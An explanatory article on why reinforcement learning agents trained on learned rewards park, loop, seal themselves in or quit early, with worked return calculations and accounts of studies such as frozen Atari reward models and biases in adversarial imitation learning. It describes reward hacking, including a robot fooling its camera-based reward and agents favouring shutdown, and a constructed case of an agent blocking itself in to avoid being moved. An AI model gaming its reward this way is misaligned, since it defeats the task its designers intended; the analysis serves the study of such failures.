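# Immobility and self-blocking in agents trained on learned rewards, and the filters used to exclude them

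## What counts as degenerate behaviour under a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical score, called the reward. In a board game, the designer can set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Tasks outside games seldom have such a simple rule. A designer who wants a robot to tidy a table may instead fit a function to human judgements or demonstrations and use its output as the reward. This function is called a reward model, and its output is the learned reward. The intended reward, which would express exactly what the designer wants, usually remains unknown.

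An agent that maximises an imperfect estimate of the intended reward can settle into behaviour nobody wanted. It may stand still, wedge itself into a corner, shuffle between two positions or end the task as soon as it can, and still collect more learned reward than it would by completing the task. Researchers call such behaviour degenerate. A designer can try to exclude it with a movement filter, training an agent on each candidate reward function and discarding the candidates whose agents move less than a set minimum. But an agent can also stay still for good reasons, or because its training went wrong, so whether the filter catches the right cases depends on what counts as degenerate.

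### A small grid

Suppose a cart starts in one corner of an eight-by-eight board and should reach an exit in the opposite corner. Obstacles fill some cells, and a few others are hazards. *Lever* (2026), a paper on reusing already trained agents, uses similar boards in its experiments, and this example borrows its simple rules. The cart can move up, down, left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to move into the edge or an obstacle. The run ends when the cart reaches the exit, steps on a hazard or uses up 64 steps, one for each cell.

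The cart is the agent, its position is the state and each move is an action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and training adjusts the policy. An episode is one run from start to finish. A self-loop is an action that leaves the state unchanged, and the cart can perform one whenever it is beside a wall by pushing against it. Some designers penalize this. *Gridworld*, an online simulation of an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, deducts one point for every attempt to leave the board. Without such a penalty, the cart loses no more points by pushing against a wall for 64 steps than by driving around.

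Training aims at a high return, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write as the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each move that precedes it. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for the move that enters the exit and 0 for every other move, and γ is 0.9. The shortest route takes 14 moves, so its return is 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. A route of 20 moves returns about 0.14, and a cart that never arrives gets 0. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

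### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe reward modelling as a division of labour. One process learns what to achieve, from human feedback, and another learns how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning. A common form of feedback is a choice between two short stretches of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The method assumes that the appeal of a clip depends on the learned rewards of its steps, added together. If the sums for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

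P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As in Elo chess ratings, the gap between two scores determines the odds. If clip A's rewards sum to 2 and clip B's sum to 1, clip A has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, while equal sums give each clip a 50 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch by adding up, over all comparisons, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

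Comparisons determine the differences between rewards but not their zero point. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the sums for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the probability of preferring one clip to the other does not change. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them. The choice of zero is harmless on a board where every episode lasts 64 steps, but when the cart can end an episode early, that choice affects whether a longer episode yields more total reward.

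The learned reward is also an extrapolation for nearly everything the agent does, because people in these experiments judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. For example, if nobody has compared a clip of a parked cart with another clip, the reward for parking is extrapolated from comparisons of other behaviour and may be wrong.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

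Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits any demonstration, including one in which a cart never leaves its corner.

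*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that later papers often give the example as a constant reward, which Mario Martin's lecture slides label a "degenerate solution". However, a nonzero constant makes all policies equally good only if all episodes last equally long. On the board above, a constant reward of 1 per step makes it optimal to prolong the episode to the 64th step, and a constant of −1 makes it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, on a hazard if one is nearest.

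Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, from the reward functions that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, which gives no separation, but it is a heuristic, and a wide separation doesn't prove that the expert had that reward in mind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the fact that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, then describe all the reward functions that could lie behind a given policy when the objective includes a bonus for randomness. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, report that the field has been moving towards estimating the whole set of feasible rewards and postponing the choice of one. A designer who does this still needs some other ground for choosing among reward functions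 that fit the data equally well.

Ng and Russell use "degeneracy" to mean that many possible rewards fit the same policy, whereas degenerate behaviour is something an agent does. The two are related because standing still is one of the optimal policies under a zero reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the learned reward, or any other proxy, while the intended reward stays flat or falls. Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two reward functions that assign the values J₁ and J₂ to policies. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

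J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if the two functions disagree about which policy is better. One of their illustrations happens to involve standing still. An agent on a line can move left, stay or move right. The intended reward follows a bell curve, and the proxy is a step function that roughly traces it. At one position, staying put beats a coin-flip trip to the left or right under the proxy and loses to it under the intended reward. So a proxy that looks like a reasonable simplification can still favour stillness wrongly.

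The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once all randomised policies are allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one of them rates every policy equally. Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability alone does not show whether the trained policy does good or harm. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. For a proxy that correlates with the intended reward, the test checks whether the best policy under the proxy earns less intended reward than a chosen reference policy. Whether a motionless agent passes depends on the reference. A parked cart earns an intended return of 0, so it fails against any reference that sometimes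 reaches the exit and passes against one that never does.

### Four kinds of degenerate behaviour

Researchers use "degenerate" loosely. Leike and colleagues apply it to agents that exploit a bug in a simulator. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies it to a model that floods a search tool with queries because the reward does not penalise them. For a movement filter, it is more useful to define degenerate behaviour narrowly, as trivial or self-defeating behaviour that scores well under the learned reward but does not do the task. The word "trivial" leaves out skilled cheating. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. That is reward hacking, but the robot had to move to do it, so a minimum-movement rule would not exclude it.

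The degenerate cases fall into four kinds, which look like this on the board if it also holds a crate that the cart can pull but not push:

| Kind | What the cart does | Can it still reach the exit? | How the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immobility | Pushes against the edge at every step | Yes | Step limit |
| Self-blocking | Backs into a dead end and pulls the crate across the opening | No | Step limit |
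| Small loop | Alternates between two neighbouring cells | Yes | Step limit |
| Ending the episode early | Drives onto the nearest hazard | No | At the hazard |

Immobility means staying in one state, or nearly so, when the task calls for movement. The nearest published term is "degenerate parking", from *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026), where an agent reaches a safe state at the boundary of its training data and stops there, often by a self-loop, to avoid penalties for going beyond the data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a theoretical example with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". Under a reward fitted to a plausible model of human choices, the optimal policy moves to the middle state and stays there for ever. It then earns −1 per step under the intended reward, the lowest average any policy can get.

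Self-blocking is acting so as to remove one's own ability to move. This is a working definition, since the term is not established and seems to have no published definition for moving agents. Similar situations appear under other names. *The Requirement Gatherers' Approach to the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest Scenario* (2020) describes grid agents that could not turn because of the blocks attached to them, and others that were "caged in" by obstacles on every side and useless for the rest of the run. Those agents followed hand-written programs, so a learned reward did not cause the problem. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) has a grid in which a wrong move drops the agent into a corner where it remains stuck for a long time. The paper describes the corner as a state of low empowerment, which is a measure of how far the agent's actions can influence where it ends up. A formal definition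 of self-blocking could start from behaviour that drives the agent's own empowerment towards zero.

A definition of self-blocking would also have to require that the agent caused the trap. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) placed walls at random, and some layouts enclosed the agent from the start. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) uses the similar term "information self-locking" for a different problem, in which language-model agents gather little information and absorb little of what they gather.

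An agent in a small loop moves without making progress. The agents in *Sight Over Site* (2025), a study of robotic inspection, often rotated in place until they reached the 100-step limit. Skalse and colleagues cite a well-known example from a racing game, in which a boat circled to collect bonus items and ignored the track. Both examples used hand-written rewards, so they illustrate the behaviour but provide little evidence of how often reward models cause it.

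Ending the episode early means making the task stop, by any means, before it is done. Leike and colleagues list an incentive for the agent to switch itself off among the standard faults of a badly specified objective. Formally, this is close to immobility, since theorists often model shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. However, an immobile agent keeps collecting the learned reward for the state it stays in, while an agent whose episode has ended collects nothing further.

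*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a known argument that parking and quitting should both be rare. A state that leads only to itself closes off every other option, so for most reward functions the agent does better to avoid it, and only a very particular reward function favours shutdown. This gives little reassurance about any one learned reward, because "most" refers to a count over all possible reward functions, and a reward model trained on human data with systematic gaps and biases is not a random draw from them. The argument does imply that parking or quitting needs a specific explanation in the reward or the environment.

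### Stillness with another explanation

Sometimes the task requires the agent to wait. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) uses a reward that the developers worked out with a professional goalkeeper. It includes penalties for needless movement, because human keepers have to save energy and the simulated one never tires. A keeper that holds its position while play is elsewhere is therefore behaving as intended.

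An agent may also stop because it has finished. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) trains a legged robot to cross small obstacles and gives it a "finish reward" for standing still near the goal. If the robot arrives early, it can complete the task and still spend most of the episode motionless.

Failed training is harder to recognise, because the agent really is failing at the task. In *A Note on Reinforcement Learning to Develop Self-defined Agents' Behavior* (2026), a simulated agent rushed towards food and got stuck halfway. The agent went straight to the food in fewer than a hundred steps when it used a network trained for 200,000 cycles. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports a cleaning agent that left two of four patches of dirt untouched. The paper attributes this to back-and-forth movement near the edges of the grid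 that remained after too little training, and notes that the agent neither hid dirt nor abandoned it, the two exploits the flawed reward encouraged. An agent can also get stuck without a learned reward. *AgentSpec* (2026) describes a language-model agent that reached a wall, turned, and searched the same row until it ran out of steps.

In principle, behaviour is degenerate if its learned return is at least as high as that of doing the task, but its intended return is much lower. Waiting and stopping on arrival are not degenerate, because their intended return is high. A badly trained agent's behaviour is not degenerate either, because both returns are low and the agent would collect more learned reward if it did the task. On the board, suppose the learned reward model gives a total of 0.25 for reaching the exit. If a cart gets a total of 0.1 for jittering beside a wall, it needs more training.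 If it gets 0.9 for the same jitter, the behaviour is degenerate and the cart needs a different reward model.

Real cases can combine a failure of training with a problem in the reward. *Sight Over Site* says that a reward term for movement helped its rotating agents escape "local minima", which suggests that training had got stuck on spinning and that spinning was perhaps never the best available policy. But the original reward had made it easy to get stuck there.

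## Why can staying put or blocking oneself score best?

An agent that stops moving halfway through a task may have found the best policy under its learned reward, because a small reward repeated at every step can add up to more than a large reward received once. How small the repeated reward can be is calculated from the definition of the return.

### When staying beats finishing

Suppose the learned reward for one cell of the board is r per step, and the cart can stay in that cell for ever. Its return is

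r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95, this comes to 20r. The cart could instead drive to the exit, which brings a single reward of 1 and ends the episode. If five unrewarded moves come before the move that enters the exit, the return is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Staying is better if 20r is more than 0.77, so the cart stops short if the reward model overrates this cell by more than about 0.039, or 4 per cent of the reward for finishing.

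For a goal with a one-off reward R that lies behind k unrewarded moves, the condition is

r > (1 − γ) γᵏ R.

The threshold depends mostly on the factor 1 − γ. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the threshold in the example from 0.039 to 0.0095, because the agent gives more weight to rewards far in the future. Designers often want a high γ so that a distant goal still influences the agent, but this also makes the agent more sensitive to small errors in the reward for nearby states. The threshold is much higher if the goal also gives a reward at every step. A cart that could stand on the exit and receive 1 per step forever would stop short only if r were above 0.77.

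The cart gains nothing by waiting for a while and then leaving. If it waits for n steps, its return is

(1 − γⁿ) × 20r + γⁿ × 0.77,

which is a weighted average of the return from staying for ever and the return from leaving at once. The average can't exceed the larger of the two, so a cart that does better by staying for one step does better still by never leaving. A step limit changes this if the cart can tell how much time remains. With r at 0.05 and six moves left, staying to the end earns about 0.26 and leaving earns 0.77, so the best policy idles for most of the episode and reaches the exit on the last move. An agent that cannot observe the time has no way of doing this.

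Because rewards can add up through repetition, it matters whether a reward marks an event or a lasting condition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate this way, but it can still change which behaviour scores best.

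Roboticists face the same choice when they train a model to estimate how much of a task is complete. If the robot's reward is the estimate itself, a robot that stops at 80 per cent collects 0.8 at every step. Rewarding the change in the estimate seems safer, because a stationary robot makes no progress. However, if p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on are the successive estimates, the discounted sum of the changes works out as

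−p₀ + (1 − γ)(p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …).

Apart from the fixed starting term, this equals the return from a reward of (1 − γ)p for every step spent at progress p. The robot therefore still gains by staying at high progress when finishing would require a step back. Suppose its progress is 0.8 and finishing requires undoing some work first, which lowers the estimate to 0.5. If the rise from 0.5 to 1 comes twelve steps later and γ is 0.95, the robot loses 0.3 now for a discounted gain of 0.27, so it does better to stay where it is.

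*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem a "semantic trap", in which a reward for intermediate steps changes the optimal policy and draws the agent away from the task. This is a theoretical argument, not an observation of robots stopping. The usual correction is to multiply the new estimate by γ before subtracting the old one, as *Event2Reward* (2026) does. With γ = 0.95, a robot that stands still at an estimate of 0.8 then receives a reward of −0.04 per step.

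### Where the agent stops

Agents often end up staying still even when nothing is wrong with the reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls a state with a self-loop a 1-cycle, and a state in which every action is a self-loop a terminal state. On the board, every cell beside a wall is a 1-cycle.

In a world without chance events, where every state is a 1-cycle (the agent can stay in it) and the reward depends only on the state, the agent gets the best long-run average reward by going to the highest-scoring state it can reach and staying there. This is because the average reward along a route cannot exceed the highest reward on that route. If two neighbouring cells score 0.8 and 0.6, alternating between them averages 0.7, while staying in the better one averages 0.8. Turner and colleagues similarly state that no reward function makes it uniquely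 optimal to alternate between two 1-cycles.

With discounting, the agent still comes to rest, but perhaps somewhere nearer. If γ is 0.95 and the cart is already in a cell that scores 0.6, staying there gives a higher return than taking ten unrewarded steps to a cell that scores 0.8, since 0.95¹⁰ × 0.8 is about 0.48.

A correct reward can have the same effect. If the intended reward is 1 for every step on the exit, and reaching the exit does not end the episode, the best policy is to drive to the exit and stop. A cart with a flawed reward also drives somewhere and stops. The two differ in where they stop, which an overall measure of movement may not detect.

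The argument depends on whether the agent can stay where it is and on what the reward is for. A cart in the middle of the actual board has no wall to push against, so it has no self-loop there. If one such cell scores 0.8, its neighbours score 0.6 and nothing else scores above 0.7, the cart does best by shuttling between that cell and a neighbour, for an average of 0.7. A reward for events, such as collecting an item that reappears, can also make an endless circuit better than stopping anywhere, as with the boat in the racing game.

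These results are compatible with a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that an agent maximising its average reward tends not to end up in any given 1-cycle. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, most of the resulting functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than that 1-cycle. In their example, a robot in a room tends not to idle at one particular spot in the centre. The theorem does not show that parking should be rare, because the robot could still idle somewhere else.

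Suppose a board has 50 free cells, the cart can reach and stay in any of them (each is a 1-cycle), and each is randomly assigned a different reward. A cart that maximises its average reward is certain to park, and the chance that it parks in any particular cell, including the exit, is 2 per cent. So the theorem implies that an agent is unlikely to stop in any one particular place, but it gives no reason to expect that agents will keep moving.

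### Why an agent might block itself

A parked cart can still drive away. One possible reason to give up that freedom through self-blocking is that something might otherwise push the cart out of a profitable cell. The following example is constructed, and none of the experiments described below contains such a case.

Suppose the cart sits in a cell that scores r = 0.2 per step. At each step there is a 10 per cent chance that another vehicle shoves it onto a hazard, after which it earns nothing. The chance of remaining in place for one more step is 0.9, which acts like a further discount, so staying is worth

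0.2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 0.145 ≈ 1.38.

If the cart pulls a crate across the opening of its dead end, the other vehicle can no longer reach it. Staying is then worth 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. The cart can never leave, but under this learned reward it would gain nothing by leaving. Staying put and blocking itself in both score higher than driving to the exit, which is worth 0.77.

Sealing the opening takes time. If it takes k steps, during which the cart earns no reward and faces no risk of a shove, the plan is worth 4 × 0.95ᵏ. This stays above 1.38 for up to 20 steps. The size of r makes no difference to that limit, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. The other assumptions do matter:

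| Change to the example | Most steps worth spending on the seal |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| The chance of a shove is 1 per cent per step | 3 |
| γ is 0.99 | 237 |
| The other vehicle can also shove the cart while it works | 6 |
| After a shove, the cart can still drive to the exit for a return of 0.77 | 14 |

Self-blocking can also make a harmless error in the reward model harmful. With r at 0.1, staying in the open is worth 0.69 and driving to the exit is worth 0.77, so a cart that cannot seal itself in drives to the exit. If a crate is available, staying behind it is worth 2, and sealing itself in scores higher than exiting even if it takes up to 18 steps. A designer who tests the reward model on a board without crates would not notice the error.

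In this example, self-blocking should not occur if nothing can dislodge the cart. Sealing the opening would then add nothing to the cart's return, and even one unrewarded step spent sealing it would lower that return.

An agent can also block itself without any outside threat if the reward model scores contact with an obstacle directly. Suppose that, in the clips people preferred, carts often brushed along a wall on their way to the exit. A model fitted to those clips could assign part of the reward to the contact. If contact scores more than 0.039 per step in the earlier example, the cart does better to press against the wall than to finish. If wedging itself between two obstacles gives more contact, or more reliable contact, the cart scores higher still by doing that, and it loses its mobility as a side effect. Removing the other vehicle from the board would prevent the first kind of self-blocking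 but not this kind.

Rewards for resemblance carry a similar risk, because an agent may be able to collect them by holding one pose that looks right. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a system that corrects a robot's actions by comparing them with stored experience. Its training reward depends partly on similarity to that experience and includes a penalty for idling. Removing the penalty lowered performance in simulated tests. This is consistent with robots collecting similarity reward while idle, but it does not prove that they stood still.

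### Atari agents with frozen reward models

Experimental evidence that agents get stuck in this way under learned rewards dates back to 2018, when it was found in fairly small networks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. In the main experiments, an agent first imitated recordings of a human expert, then learned by trial and error from a reward model fitted to comparisons between 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.

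The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them collected at the start. In most runs a program made the comparisons, choosing the clip that earned more points in the game. Training lasted 50 million steps, and every 100,000 steps the researchers updated the reward model with new comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour.

They then tested what happens without these updates. They took the reward model from the most successful run for each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier, since it no longer shifts while the agent is learning. In no game did the new agent do significantly better, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. As training went on, the learned reward rose sharply and the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues show the collapse in charts and do not list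 the final scores. They do list average scores for agents whose reward models kept receiving updates, which give a sense of what there was to lose:

| Game | Expert demonstrations | Agent with an updated reward model | Agent trained on the true game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

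The charts plot learned reward against game score for only one run per game, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

Several features of the setup favour staying put. The researchers hid the signals that a life or a game had ended, which turned play into one continuous episode. They set γ to 0.99, so staying in a state for ever is worth 100 times its reward per step. They also rescaled the learned reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the compared clips. A state that scores one standard deviation above the average gives 0.05 per step, so staying there for ever is worth 5, as much as a one-off reward 100 standard deviations above the average.

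Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the failures, and Marklund and colleagues describe two of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and it stays on the top rung indefinitely instead of going on. In Private Eye, a suspect hides behind a window. The agent paces left and right below the window in a small loop, collecting learned reward but no points. It occasionally jumps towards the suspect but misses.

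### Confusing means with ends

Marklund and colleagues explain the top-rung example as a confusion of means with ends. Reaching the rung is an instrumental goal, useful only because it leads to the key. Completing the level is the terminal goal, the one wanted for its own sake. ("Terminal" has a different meaning here than in "terminal state".) If a reward model gives the rung a score of its own, it rewards the means as if it were the end, and the agent can keep collecting that score by staying on the rung.

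Their definition uses the intended reward r and a measure of how promising each state is, written V*. To find V* for a state, suppose that the agent follows the best policy from there and add up the amounts by which its rewards exceed or fall short of the best long-run average. The top rung has a low r and a high V*. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k allow for changes of scale and zero point, neither of which affects which policy has the best average. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the learned reward is nine parts reward to one part promise.

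In the three-state example from the previous section, the agent starts in a "common" state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and the agent may stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the terminal goal, receives a reward of M once, and returns to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, the highest rate any policy can achieve. The rate is low because of the long wait in the common state.

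Now let β be 0.1. If we set V* to zero at the common state, V* at the instrumental goal is about 18.6, because the reward of 20 is only one move away. The learned reward there is therefore 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96. Staying at the instrumental goal earns this reward every step, while continuing to make rounds earns only about 0.21 per step, so the optimal policy under the learned reward is to stay.

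Marklund and colleagues derive an exact condition in an appendix. If the common state scores 0, the agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever that goal's learned reward exceeds ε/(1 + ε) times the terminal goal's learned reward. With ε at 0.01, the threshold is about 1 per cent of the terminal goal's learned reward. As in the staying condition, a small repeated reward outweighs a large one that the agent can rarely collect.

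The main theorem generalises the example. The agent stays at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough, however slight the conflation, provided the conflation does not shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², or above 900 when β is 0.1. These bounds are far stricter than necessary, since an M of 20 was enough in the example. But slighter conflation requires more extreme values of M and ε. With β at 0.01 and ε at 0.001, the formulas in the proof give a minimum M of about 111.

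Another theorem shows how ordinary reward learning could produce the confusion. Suppose people judge a clip by its rewards plus the promise of its end state, while the standard method assumes they judge by the rewards alone. If each comparison shows two single moves from the same starting state, the reward for that state cancels out and only the promise of the two end states affects the choice. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward then equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state world, any M slightly above 1 is then enough to trap the agent when ε is small. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and promise.

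A learned reward that partly reflects future prospects is not always harmful. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues on rewards that measure how far each action falls short of the best available one. Under such a reward, the best action scores 0 and wasting time on a ladder scores less than 0, so the optimal policies do not change. But approximate versions of this reward worked badly in their experiments.

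The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and promising but poorly rewarded ones are easy to revisit, but they leave a general proof to later work. They also consider their definition of conflation too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V*. One of their practical examples is a hypothetical AI therapist treating a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder, who learns to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the reward model rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist would collect the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

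The Atari cases only partly fit the theory. Marklund and colleagues themselves treat the jumps in Private Eye as a separate problem, in which the reward model seems to reward nearly catching the suspect. The theorem about reward learning also assumes that people look ahead when they compare clips, but in most of the Atari runs a program compared the points earned within each clip, without looking ahead. The frozen reward models probably came from such runs, because Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs for each game and had only one run per game with human comparisons when they checked their reward models.

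The length of the clips is another possible explanation. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they suggest that agents exploited this imprecise timing. A comparison may show that the clip with the key is better, but it does not show which of the 25 steps earned the points. If the model spreads a reward of 1 evenly over all 25, each step gets 0.04. With γ at 0.99, staying forever in a state just before the key is worth a discounted total of 4.

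Some runs also added automatic comparisons that preferred the expert's clips to the agent's, regardless of score. These could have credited the expert's climb up the ladder. In both cases, states that lead to a reward acquire a score themselves, so the result looks like conflation even though nobody considered what would happen next.

The runs with human comparisons give more direct evidence that people reward the means to a goal. In Pong and Breakout, people valued hitting the ball above scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. People also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died,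 although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive.

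## How do reward signs, penalties and caution teach an agent to stop or quit?

The passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge had learned from people who marked down deaths. Penalties can make inaction attractive, and so can the zero point of the learned reward, which is easier to overlook. The agent receives nothing after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 for every step that would have followed. This is why, in the earlier example, the cart did best to prolong the episode when the reward was a constant 1 per step and to end it quickly when the reward was a constant −1.

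If every step scores c, an episode of n steps returns

c + γc + … + γⁿ⁻¹c = c (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a reward c of 0.1 per step, a cart that idles for all 64 steps gets 1.92, and one that drives to the exit in 14 moves gets 1.02. Changing c to −0.1 makes both totals negative, so driving to the exit beats idling. But driving onto a hazard two moves away beats both, because it loses only 0.195.

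### Three reward formulas in imitation learning

The sign of the reward has caused the most trouble in adversarial imitation learning, which trains the agent's policy network against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from an expert's demonstrations and not from the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns to act like the expert. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016.

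Researchers commonly turn D into a reward in one of three ways, shown here with natural logarithms:

| Reward per step | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

All three formulas rise with D, so they rank single actions in the same order. They differ in how an action scores relative to the end of the episode, which scores 0. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL and its successors assign this zero implicitly. An always-positive reward then favours long episodes whatever the expert did (survival bias), and an always-negative one favours short episodes (termination bias).

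Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a world of three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and from there to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead step back from the second state to the first, go forward again and then finish. Half of this agent's moves are the expert's first move, a quarter are steps back and a quarter are the final move. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the first move, D = 0 for the step back and D = 2/3 for the final move. With the reward −log(1 − D), these moves earn about 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the detour returns 2.44 in total, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route.

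The expert's route wins only if the first move earns less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward of the final move, or about 2 per cent when γ is 0.99. The actual ratio is 63 per cent, so the route wins only if γ is below about 0.73, far lower than designers normally choose.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that a perfect discriminator would not help. Let it give a reward R for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One move before the goal, the agent can finish and collect R. It can also make a wrong move, recover with a correct one, and repeat this for ever, which is worth

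γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²).

The staying condition also applies to a small loop in which only every second move earns a reward. Looping yields at least as much discounted reward as finishing once γ reaches 0.618, and about 50 times as much when γ is 0.99.

The third formula should remove the incentive to loop, since a wrong move now earns −R. A looping agent receives −R + γR − γ²R and so on, which sums to −R/(1 + γ), always less than the return from finishing. An agent that ends the episode in the wrong place also receives a final −R instead of +R. Jena and colleagues call such formulas neutral because their values can be positive or negative.

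The proof assumes a perfect discriminator that treats right and wrong moves symmetrically. Early in training, the agent's behaviour is almost always easy to distinguish from the expert's, so D is low and the neutral reward is negative at nearly every step. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that at this stage agents often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

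A reward model fitted to human comparisons can have the same fault, but its direction depends on chance because comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the reward's zero point.

If the reward model on the board is perfect except that it adds a constant c to every step, entering the exit scores 1 + c and every other move scores c. The exit is 14 moves away, a hazard is two moves away, γ is 0.95, and the cart cannot observe how much time is left. When c is above 0.057, idling until the step limit earns a higher return than driving to the exit. When c is below −0.062, driving onto the hazard does. A positive or negative error of about 6 per cent of the reward for finishing is therefore enough to make the exit the worse choice, and comparing clips of equal length would not reveal the error.

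Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero. This sets the additive constant, but it makes an average step worth exactly as much as the end of the episode, which may be wrong for the task. Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the ends of lives and games from the agent. In an endless episode, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot change which policy is best.

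*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from human data. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, adapt the three-state world to test for this fault. The agent can alternate between two states until the tenth step, or move from the second state to a third that ends the episode. Every state has a true reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep going in EarlyTerm+ and quit at the first opportunity in EarlyTerm−. An algorithm with a fixed bias towards continuing or quitting will pass one test and fail the other.

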